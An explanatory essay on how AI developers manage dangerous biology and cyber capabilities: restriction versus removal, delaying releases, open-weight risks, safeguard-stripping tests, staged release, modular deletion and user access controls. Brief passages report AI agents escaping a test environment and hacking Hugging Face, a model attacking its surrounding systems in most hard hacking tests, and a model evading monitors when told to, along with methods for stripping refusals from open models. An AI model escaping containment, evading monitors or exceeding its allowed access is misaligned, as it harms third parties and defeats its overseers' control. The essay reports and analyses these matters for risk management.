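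The third premise is true of every safeguard tested so far. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee its protections against attackers who keep adapting. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring have to catch the other 8.5%. Removal can also fail, so this premise doesn't favor removal until someone compares the two failure rates.

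Whether a single safeguard failure is enough to cause harm depends on how many steps the attacker needs help with. OpenAI, for example, divides making a biological threat into five stages. It counts monitoring as a safeguard if it catches a user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, so a restriction can still work even if it lets some answers through. Monitoring becomes less effective as models become more autonomous. If a model can plan and execute an entire attack from a single instruction, which is part of OpenAI's definition of Critical in cybersecurity, there may be no later chance to intervene.

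The fifth premise often fails, because anyone with a model's weights can easily undo the filtering of public data from its training set, and the ability to find software flaws is hard to separate from ordinary programming skill. If a developer cannot remove a capability, a rule that it "must be absent" can only mean that the developer must not train the model or must not release it.

Removing a capability may also hinder the people who work to prevent a catastrophe. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits even its restrictions will block some work by agencies and businesses trying to fix vulnerabilities. But restrictions allow exceptions for defenders, whereas removal would deny all of them the model's help while attackers might turn to a rival's model.

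### Where severity enters the calculation

A simple model separates the effect of severity from that of the other factors. Let *n* be the number of serious attempts to misuse a model each year, and *u* the uplift, here the increase in an attacker's chance of causing the catastrophe once they get the model's help. Let *q* be the chance that an attacker gets this help despite restriction, and *r* the chance that they get it despite removal. The number of catastrophes per year that removal prevents, compared with restriction, is on average

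$$\Delta = n\,u\,(q - r)$$

Severity does not appear in this formula. If few people try to cause the harm, if the model adds little to what they could do anyway, or if removal lets through as much misuse as restriction does, then Δ is close to zero however severe the harm would be. These three factors correspond to likelihood, uplift and the strength of the safeguards, and a developer has to estimate all of them before it can use severity to choose a treatment.

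Severity determines how much a small Δ matters. With invented figures of 100 attempts a year, an uplift of 0.1 percentage points, and failure rates of 5% for restriction and 1% for removal, removal would prevent 0.004 catastrophes a year, or one every 250 years. If each catastrophe would kill a million people, removal would still prevent an average of 4,000 deaths a year, and a developer would need a very good reason to choose restriction instead. If each would kill ten people, the same probabilities would hardly matter. This is the sound part of the argument from severity: when the stakes are extreme, a developer should give up a lot for a modest reduction in risk, though the sacrifice is wasted if removal doesn't reduce the risk.

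The failure rates are the hardest to estimate. A new universal jailbreak, or a classifier left off by mistake, can raise *q* for every attacker at once, so an average from months without such failures may be far too low. If the weights leak, *q* rises to nearly 1 for whoever has them, while *r* depends on how hard the removed capability is to restore. It therefore makes sense that all the frameworks pair restriction with security for the weights. If the model stays on the developer's computers and filtering its training data has worked, *r* can be very low, because most users cannot retrain the model and can only supply the missing material in a prompt. The formula leaves out defenders and the option of combining the two methods, which would usually fail less often than either alone.

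Averages do not capture whether a harm is irreversible. A developer that is unsure about the risk has good reason to start with the cautious choice, because it can relax that choice later but cannot reverse an epidemic. Starting cautiously does not require removing the capability, since a developer can also begin with a very broad block, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

Severity can justify requiring that attackers be unable to use a capability, which is a weaker requirement than removing it. A developer can meet this requirement by removing the capability or by restricting its use in a way attackers can't get around. If the developer can do neither, it can choose not to release the model.

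### Delaying or withholding a model

OpenAI took this third option with Astra for about four weeks. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical capability and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity.

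The delay overlapped with a second event, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026) reports that Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the incident and held back its largest run until August 28.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI also announced that its safeguards were now sufficient, and it released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). During the delay, OpenAI changed the policy layer, the security around training, and the model's tendency to stay within its instructions, but the capability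 stayed in the weights.

OpenAI tested that tendency by giving models very hard hacking tasks and watching whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The monitoring results were less encouraging, because Astra controlled its written reasoning better than its predecessor and sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to. Those monitors are among the safeguards that justified the release.

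It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its commitment to halt development. It continued smaller-scale work on Astra under tighter controls, and its position in August was that the model *might* be Critical. By the time it confirmed the rating, it considered the safeguards adequate. A strict reader could object that the framework calls for extreme caution with any model forecast to reach Critical, and that OpenAI's September posts describe the new safeguards but give neither a general standard for Critical models nor a figure for the remaining risk.

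Anthropic has made its commitment to delay more conditional. Until February 2026, it promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. The current policy commits Anthropic to delay as needed in two situations, both involving models that could largely automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

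Its reason is a collective action problem. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one developer alone, but a weaker one to a short delay or to withholding a capability that no rival offers. Every developer can also make this argument about the others, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

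On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Pausing release keeps the public from using capabilities that already exist, while postponing training delays the creation of a more dangerous model that could be stolen, misused by staff or act on its own.

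Unlike removal, withholding a model works for any capability, including those entangled with everything else the model does. It is also easy to reverse. But it denies the model's benefits to everyone outside the developer, so it shuts out vaccine researchers and ordinary users as well as attackers. The developer also still holds weights that someone could steal. Withholding is therefore most useful for gaining time to finish work already under way, such as retraining a classifier or preparing a filtered version of the model.

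All three companies allow for the possibility that a rival releases a similar model in the meantime, but under different conditions. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that OpenAI publicly admits the change and stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic requires its board and an independent trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on reasoning about competitors' models. Google treats the weaker safeguards of other public models as one factor in judging its own risk. It may also accept less security for the weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks.

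## How the model is distributed

Google's exception for open release matters a great deal because anyone who downloads a model's weights can discard most of the safeguards that the frameworks rely on. A developer can keep a model for internal use, host it for customers, let customers fine-tune it on the developer's computers, install it on customers' machines, or publish the weights. The developer's control decreases in roughly that order.

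### From internal use to public weights

When only a developer's own staff use a model, the developer can log every request, change the model overnight or switch it off. The developer still has to make sure the safeguards are running, which Anthropic failed to do for its contractors.

With hosted access, customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. The whole policy layer still applies, and the developer can replace the model if something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives an example from April 2025, when OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update had made the model excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm.

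Some developers also offer hosted fine-tuning, in which a customer supplies training data and the developer trains and runs a customised version of the model. The developer keeps the weights, so it can still filter requests, close accounts and withdraw the model, but training on the customer's data can undo the model's refusals. The developer can inspect the data first, but customers can disguise harmful examples, and no one has a reliable way to detect this. Filters on the customised model therefore matter more than they do for ordinary hosted access.

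Installing the model on a customer's machines suits organisations that cannot send their data elsewhere. The contract can require the customer to keep the filters on and delete the model when asked, but the developer depends on the customer to comply. Two technical measures could give the developer back some control. Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips. Split deployment keeps some of the model's layers on the developer's servers, so the customer never has the whole model. Both have serious problems, according to *Open Technical Problems*. Hardware locking needs specialised equipment. With split deployment, attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part of a small model, and researchers do not yet know how much harder this is for large models.

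A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all control over it. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month by early 2026, and OpenAI could not have reversed that release as it reversed the GPT-4o update. Licence terms are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Meta's open models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. A developer that regrets a release can still do a little to limit the model's use. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute, suggests halting downloads to slow the spread and offering a safer replacement so that people abandon the old model sooner.

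| Form of distribution | Trained refusals | Filters, monitoring and account rules | Can the developer recall the model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use | Work unless staff switch to a version without them | All available | Yes |
| Hosted access | Work, apart from jailbreaks | All available | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A customer's training data can undo them | All available | Yes |
| Installation on a customer's machines | A customer who can reach the weights can undo them | Depend on the customer or on secure hardware | Only if the customer complies or the hardware enforces it |
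| Public weights | Anyone can undo them | Users can discard them | No |

A capability that the developer has really removed stays absent under all five arrangements, but if the weights are public, the only obstacle to restoring it is the resources required.

### Theft as unplanned distribution

A thief who copies the weights of a hosted model can do anything that a user of published weights can do. The developer cannot recall the copy and may not know that it exists. Unlike publication, theft may give only one group access to the weights, and that group may have good reasons not to share them.

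An intelligence agency able to steal well-guarded weights probably also has the resources to restore a missing capability, so removing the capability offers little protection against it. Removal is more useful if the agency later sells or leaks the weights to people with fewer resources.

The usual scale for protection against theft comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer should be able to stop:

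1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Standard operations by the most capable state hacking organisations.
5. Operations to which those organisations give top priority.

RAND's scale of attackers runs from roughly one person with a few days and up to $1,000 to about a thousand specialists with years to work and up to $1 billion. Among other measures, RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. Installing a model on customers' machines puts the weights on more systems and within reach of more people, so an attacker could steal them by breaking into the computers of the least careful customer.

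The levels measure how secure a model is, not how dangerous it is, so a developer can't use them alone to determine which level a given model needs. Anthropic thinks models that can help create new biological weapons probably need level 4 across the industry, which is a judgement about who would want to steal them.

### What stripped models can do

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI, measures how much dangerous ability trained refusals suppress. It defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

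The team tested five Llama-3 models from Meta, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen-2.5 models from Alibaba, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed the models' refusals in two ways. The first was to fine-tune each model on just 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The second was refusal ablation, which is the kind of single edit that Proud and Fram describe and needs no training.

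No public test asks truly dangerous questions and supplies expert answers, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. The researchers therefore combined two measurements:

$$E = A \times C$$

A is accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of harmless questions that O'Brien and colleagues also used. C is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers, and E is the estimate of "effective dangerous capabilities". For biology, the harmful requests were 283 questions written by another model.

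Among the Llama models, accuracy in biology rose from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and stripping the safeguards barely changed it. But the original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while the stripped models answered up to 95%. E stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models, regardless of size, but grew with size in the stripped models. The Qwen models showed the same pattern. A developer that tests only the version with safeguards could therefore conclude that its largest model is no more dangerous than its smallest.

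Fine-tuning also lowered the Llama models' quality scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. Refusal ablation caused almost no such decline, but the team lacked the hardware to apply it to the 405-billion-parameter model.

Dombrowski and colleagues call E only a proxy. A model may comply with a harmful request and still answer it badly, because the harmful questions may be harder than the test questions. The growth with model size seems solid, and E may understate it, because the smallest model scored 55% in biology, not far above the 46% that comes from always picking the longest answer.

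### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Removing a model's refusals reveals what it can already do, but an attacker with the weights can also train it to do more. OpenAI tried to estimate how much more before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, biology and cybersecurity. For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating threats, gave the model a web browser, and trained it on the tasks by trial and error. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to solve hacking challenges in a programming environment.

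The resulting models performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High threshold for biology. OpenAI also compared them with other open models. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released it. Hundreds of versions with the refusals removed soon appeared.

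The comparison with o3 is informative only because o3 fell below an absolute threshold. An open model that is weaker than a closed one could still be dangerous, because the closed model's users have to get past its filters. The tests also depended on OpenAI's skill at making its own model dangerous, and later attackers may have better methods. Even so, they gave a much better estimate of what an attacker could do than testing the finished product would have.

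Few other developers have done the same. According to *Open Technical Problems*, no developer was known by March 2026 to have reported such tests before releasing any other leading open-weight model. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, has since done a fine-tuning study of this kind on its model Inkling. The Chinese company Z.ai published no safety framework for its open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was set.

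### How far open models trail closed ones

The most recent estimate, from October 2026, puts the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. It comes from *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI. For capabilities in general, Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026.

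Two government bodies tested the earlier GLM-5.2 in the summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 performed as well on cybersecurity as a closed model released four months earlier, and as well overall as one released six months earlier.

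These figures depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are harder to train for. Z.ai's own results also look better than Epoch AI's estimate. On one public test of finding known software flaws, GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released.

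Open models can be dangerous even if they lag closed ones by several months. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but not yet delivered to users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. If the present pace holds, capabilities that only closed models have today will probably be available in open ones within a year.

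### The argument against publishing

Developers cannot enforce restrictions on a model once they publish its weights. The simplest argument about open weights is therefore that if a capability is dangerous enough to require restriction in a hosted model, the developer must either remove it or not publish the weights.

Anyone who wants to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model can do so, but many users never try. AISI's researchers think that filters released alongside the weights still help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and that companies can build them into their own products. The filters offer little protection against epidemics or major cyberattacks, because the people to worry about will remove them.

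The conclusion needs more support, because it assumes that removal or withholding would keep the capability from attackers. An attacker can choose among all the models available. Let *n* be the number of attackers each year, and let each *p* be the chance that one of them succeeds: with this model as published ($p_M$), with the best alternative ($p_A$), or with this model after removal and any attempt to restore the capability ($p_R$). If attackers always pick whichever model helps most, removal prevents

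$$n\,[\max(p_M,\, p_A) - \max(p_R,\, p_A)]$$

successful attacks a year. The formula expresses marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already there.

Suppose 100 attackers try each year, each with a 0.3% chance of success using the published model, or 0.1% if the capability is removed. If they have no useful alternative, removal prevents 0.2 attacks a year, or one every five years. If another open model already gives them a 0.2% chance, removal prevents only 0.1 a year. If the other model is as useful to them as this one, removal prevents none, and legitimate users still lose the capability.

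Thinking Machines Lab used this kind of reasoning for Inkling. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company writes that because Inkling was not among the most capable models, it mainly asked whether publishing it would add material risk beyond existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

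Özcan and colleagues object that, under such a test, every release raises the level against which developers judge the next one. If each new model is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the best open model before it, fourteen releases will roughly double the danger, though no single developer has added much. The test also does little to restrain the leading developer, whose choice matters most. A developer whose open model would be the first to have some capability has no alternative to compare it with.

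Even the leading developer may gain only time, since others are likely to catch up. According to AISI, defenders can use the lag between closed and open models to find and fix weaknesses with the strongest closed systems before attackers get similar tools. A short delay is more useful in cybersecurity than in biology, because a few months is long enough to patch a lot of software but not to develop and stockpile vaccines against an unknown virus.

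### When removal is cheap to undo

Removal also achieves little if attackers can easily reverse it, because $p_R$ is then close to $p_M$. Viral proteins are the clearest case. Filtering can also fail from the start, as *Open Technical Problems* reports it did when OpenAI's researchers tried it on gpt-oss. AISI's researchers still rate filtering as one of the two most important techniques for open models, along with audits that give outsiders full access to the weights.

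Filtering the original training data may not address the source of a model's hacking ability. According to Z.ai's description of its model, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from the later stages of training. In those stages, its hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai expected, and its scores on tests of exploiting flaws more than doubled. Filtering the original data might have made both models weaker, but it could not have targeted a skill that grew so much afterwards.

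The argument against publishing weights is strongest for a developer whose open model would be the first with a dangerous capability. If the knowledge removed from the model is hard to reassemble, removal may make publication reasonable. If anyone can download that knowledge, or if the capability is part of ordinary programming skill, the developer has to choose between withholding the weights and accepting that attackers will have the capability.

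### What openness is good for

Withholding a model's weights has drawbacks. An organisation can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. A vaccine group that a hosted service wrongly refuses could use an open model instead, but so could an attacker.

Open weights also help safety research. Outside researchers can examine a model's internal activity and test attacks that a hosted service would not allow. AISI needs access to weights for some of its work, and much of the evidence on filtering and unlearning comes from models whose weights the researchers had. Thinking Machines Lab adds that without strong open models, the knowledge of how to train and run AI could end up with only a few companies, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern AI.

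Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't change its defences that quickly. Papadatos's argument is stronger for organisations that are slow to install updates. Delangue may be right about well-staffed technology companies. No one has measured whether attackers or defenders benefit more across the whole economy.

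In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) points out that most capable open models are now Chinese and argues that the United States should make safer ones a national priority. If all careful developers keep their models closed, people who want an open model will use one from a less careful developer. This is a good reason to publish useful models that lack the worst capabilities, but it does little to justify publishing a capability that no other open model has.

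### Releasing weights in stages

Several proposals replace the choice between open and closed with a series of steps. Thinking Machines Lab suggests starting with monitored hosted access, then adding hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders, widening access only when the evidence supports it. Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open but restrict those above a danger threshold. Credentialed researchers could apply to download the restricted models' weights, much as they now apply for medical data from the UK Biobank, and others could experiment in a closed environment without access to the weights.

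A developer can reverse any stage of release that comes before downloads, so it can learn from misuse and change its plans. Letting verified users download the weights is riskier, because a single recipient could leak them to everyone. A biomedical database can be leaked in the same way, but a leaked model can also carry out tasks for whoever obtains it.

Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, then published the weights after two weeks of evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks may be long enough to find and fix some serious flaws, but it is short compared with the lag of several months between closed and open models. Epoch AI's Firefox results came out about two months after the release.

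DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has gone further, at least in its written policy. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a framework from December that assesses hosted services and downloadable weights separately. It places each model in one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

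| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further risk analysis, mitigation and approval |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

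The two lower tiers apply marginal risk as a rule, so a model's tier can change even when the model does not. If a competitor releases a better open model, an unchanged DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1 and no longer need special approval. The red lines add a limit that should not shift when a rival publishes something stronger, which partly answers the objection about a moving target.

DeepSeek tests models intended for open release without the filters of its hosted service, which is closer to how outsiders will run them. To learn what attackers could do, it would also have to strip the trained refusals and try malicious fine-tuning. An ethics committee of at least seven people from DeepSeek's own management and staff decides on approval at L2 and above, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report by the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. The committee can invite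 outside experts, but the company itself decides whether to release a model openly, which it cannot undo.

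## Giving different users different capabilities

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can give some users a capability and withhold it from others. The vaccine group could then get help with virology that an anonymous user could not. This approach makes sense when some people legitimately need the capability and the developer can tell who they are.

### What removal costs legitimate users

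Removal takes a capability away from everyone, including the people working to prevent the harm. The developer can give it back to a virologist who has proved her identity only by training the filtered model further or keeping a second model for her. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that broadly suppressing dual-use scientific capabilities could impede medicine, public health and defensive research. It recommends, among other safeguards, tying access to verified users and purposes.

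The harm from losing a capability depends on what legitimate users would have done with it and what they can use instead. Their share of the traffic is a poor measure of this harm, because a few hundred vaccine researchers may do work that millions of people depend on. Legitimate users lose little if another developer offers them a similar model, but the loss could be serious if attackers have such a model and defenders don't.

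A developer can restrict some parts of a subject more than others. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biology questions a model should refuse, recommends removing one class of content from the training data and refusing it to everyone except researchers who test the filter. It also recommends giving verified scientists access to another class under institutional oversight, but keeping some material on the most dangerous regulated pathogens restricted even for them.

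### Between one filtered model and one restricted model

The most direct way to give users different capabilities is to train two models, one on all the data and one on filtered data, and give only vetted users access to the first. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call separately trained models the gold standard, but consider them too expensive for the largest developers because every combination of capabilities needs its own training run. A cheaper method is to train one filtered model and then teach the missing subject to a copy of it. The developer can also leave the filtered model unchanged and put the new knowledge in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that it attaches only for vetted users.

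Another option is to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the weights and store it in a restricted database, which the model can search only when it is working for a vetted user. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments suggest that this could work, since models trained on filtered data answered questions well when the prompt contained the relevant text. The developer could log every search and withdraw a document at any time. But the model might still be poor at tasks that require broad experience with the subject, which looking up papers does not provide. The developer also could not add circuit breaking, because it would stop the model from using the dangerous text it retrieves.

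*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes something close to such a database. Approved researchers run their code on the data inside a secure "trusted research environment" and can take out only outputs that pass a risk check. The proposal is meant for training AI models on pathogen data, so a developer would have to adapt it for a model that looks up the data while answering.

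The remaining option is to train one model with removable parts, each holding one dual-use subject. The table compares these arrangements, assuming that the filtering or separation works.

| Arrangement | Can a jailbreak by an ordinary user reach the capability? | What a thief who copies all the stored weights gets | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two separately trained models | No | The capability | A training run for every combination |
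| Filtered model with an adapter | No | The capability | The adapter may be too small to hold a large subject |
| Filtered model with a restricted database | No, unless the user supplies the text | A model without the capability | Facts without the skill that training gives |
| One model with removable modules | No | The capability | Untested in the largest models |
| One full model with looser safeguards for vetted users | Yes | The capability | Depends entirely on the policy layer |

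All but the last arrangement make jailbreaks much less useful, because the model that ordinary users get lacks the dangerous capabilities. Attackers would have to pass the vetting, take over an approved account or steal the weights.

### How gradient-routed modules work

Roland works at AE Studio, a technology company that developed the modular method with researchers at Anthropic. They call it GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. A gradient is the signal that determines how each weight should change after a prediction error, and routing controls which weights receive it.

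A standard language model consists of many layers, each with a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM places several smaller blocks beside each large one, one for every dual-use subject. The small blocks for virology, taken together across all the layers, form the virology module. Everything else in the model is the core. The output of the blocks in a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

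Here $E_1$ is the core block, the other $E_i$ are the small blocks, and each $m_i$ is a switch set to 0 or 1. The core's switch is always 1. Training and deletion then work as follows:

1. The developer labels each piece of training text as general or as belonging to one dual-use subject.
2. When the model trains on general text, the core makes the prediction and learns from the error. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module also takes part and learns, so that the core gets used to working with or without the modules.
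3. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the error, but the core does so only with a set probability. The other modules stay off and learn nothing.
4. After training, the developer sets the virology switch to 0 in every layer, or deletes the module's weights.

In the main experiment of Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the core learned from about half of the dual-use text, although the paper gives a simpler account in which the core is frozen for all of it. Letting the core learn from some of this text makes the model better at the subject when the module is on, but more knowledge of the subject remains after the developer deletes the module.

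The idea has several forerunners. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues built DEMix, a model with a separate module for each subject but no shared core, so every module had to learn basic language separately. Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in 2024, and *Beyond Data Filtering* applied a related technique to a single removable part of the weights. GRAM combines a shared core with several modules that the developer can switch on in any combination, so one training run with four modules produces 16 versions of the model.

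### What the experiments found

To compare models on different subjects, Roland and colleagues use a measure they call the compute ratio:

$$CR(M, D) = \frac{L_D^{-1}(\ell(M, D))}{L_D^{-1}(\ell(B, D))}$$

M is the model being tested, D the subject and ℓ the model's prediction error. B is a baseline model, trained in the ordinary way on all the data. The function $L_D^{-1}$ gives the number of training steps B needed to reach a given error. If B trained for 100,000 steps and M predicts virology papers as well as B did at step 60,000, M has a compute ratio of 0.6. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects the developer wants to keep and as low as possible for the rest.

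Even a perfectly filtered model scores above 0, because knowing grammar and general science helps it predict any virology paper. It is therefore more useful to compare a model's score with a filtered model's score than with 0. Prediction also improves more and more slowly as training continues, so a ratio of 0.6 can correspond to a fairly small difference in error.

The team began with a small model and two million synthetic children's stories, treating four of the 48 topics as if they were dual-use. GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one of the deleted topics, GRAM scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for filtering.

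The more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general data (web pages, code and scientific papers) and about 40 million tokens on each of four dual-use subjects. These were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised or proprietary code. GRAM matched filtering both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. It produced five versions of the model from one training run, whereas filtering needed a separate run for each.

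The team then tried to restore the deleted subjects by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted roughly as well as filtering did. An unlearning method applied to a finished model did much worse, and fine-tuning reversed most of its effect. But the attack was weak compared with that of O'Brien and colleagues, who used about 600 times as many tokens against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that we should expect a stronger attacker to recover part of a capability even from a filtered model. If a developer deletes a module and publishes the remaining weights, the deletion will probably protect no better than filtering would have.

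Adapters did about as well as GRAM in this test. The researchers think the small amount of dual-use text favoured adapters, which may not have room for a larger subject. GRAM did better when several subjects were turned on at once. Its virology score stayed the same when the other modules were active, whereas combining adapters generally lowered performance on each subject.

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering and adapters came when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. The other two methods have to treat unlabelled text as general, so the model learns virology from every unlabelled virology paper. With GRAM, the core and all the modules learn from unlabelled text together. The average compute ratio on deleted subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for each of the other methods. The researchers suggest that once a module has specialised in virology, it absorbs most of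 what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers, but they have not tested this directly. This matters because real filters miss a lot, as Chen and colleagues found with weapons text.

Finally, the team trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, and the gap between kept and deleted subjects widened as the models grew. Deleted subjects were also harder to restore in larger models, but the researchers used the same half a million tokens to restore them at every size, so the attack became smaller relative to the original training. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion did not fit the trend.

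Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. All the tests measured how well models predict text, not whether they can carry out a dangerous task. Nobody has checked whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would spread a module's knowledge back into the core. GRAM also cannot separate entangled capabilities. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, but the core would keep the programming skill needed to find security flaws. Modules therefore look more promising for virology than for hacking.

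### Checking users as well as requests

Modules let a developer switch a capability on for particular users, but the developer still has to decide which users. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts with the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but an attacker could use it to work out how a virus might escape the immune system. Users can easily invent a reason for asking, so Wybitul proposes that developers check facts that are harder to fake, such as identity documents, institutional affiliation and government certificates.

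Under this proposal, the developer and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and choose a check for each. Basic biology would be open to everyone. Protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR might require an identity check, which costs less than $2 per user. The question about surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. As the model writes an answer, the system identifies the answer's category and looks up whether the user has permission. If the user doesn't, the system can refuse and explain which check they would have to pass, or in doubtful cases allow the answer and log it for review.

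Wybitul considered identifying the category with separate models, classifiers or specialised modules inside one model. A module would hold the knowledge and also act as an alarm, because the system would detect when it became active. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid detection would lose access to the knowledge. GRAM has since shown that such modules can hold knowledge of a subject, but the developer chooses in advance which ones are on, so they don't act as alarms.

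Wybitul argues that access controls are strictly better than the current situation for requests that a developer would otherwise refuse, because a legitimate user can still accept the refusal but can now also apply for access. This is right as long as the checks keep out almost everyone dangerous. Otherwise, some attackers will get answers that nobody could get before.

Requests that developers currently answer are a harder case. An attacker can split a forbidden question into several innocent-looking ones, and access controls prevent this only if ordinary users also have to verify themselves before asking those questions. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries to Claude. That is a reasonable estimate of the overall inconvenience to users, but biologists, medical staff and students would bear nearly all of that inconvenience.

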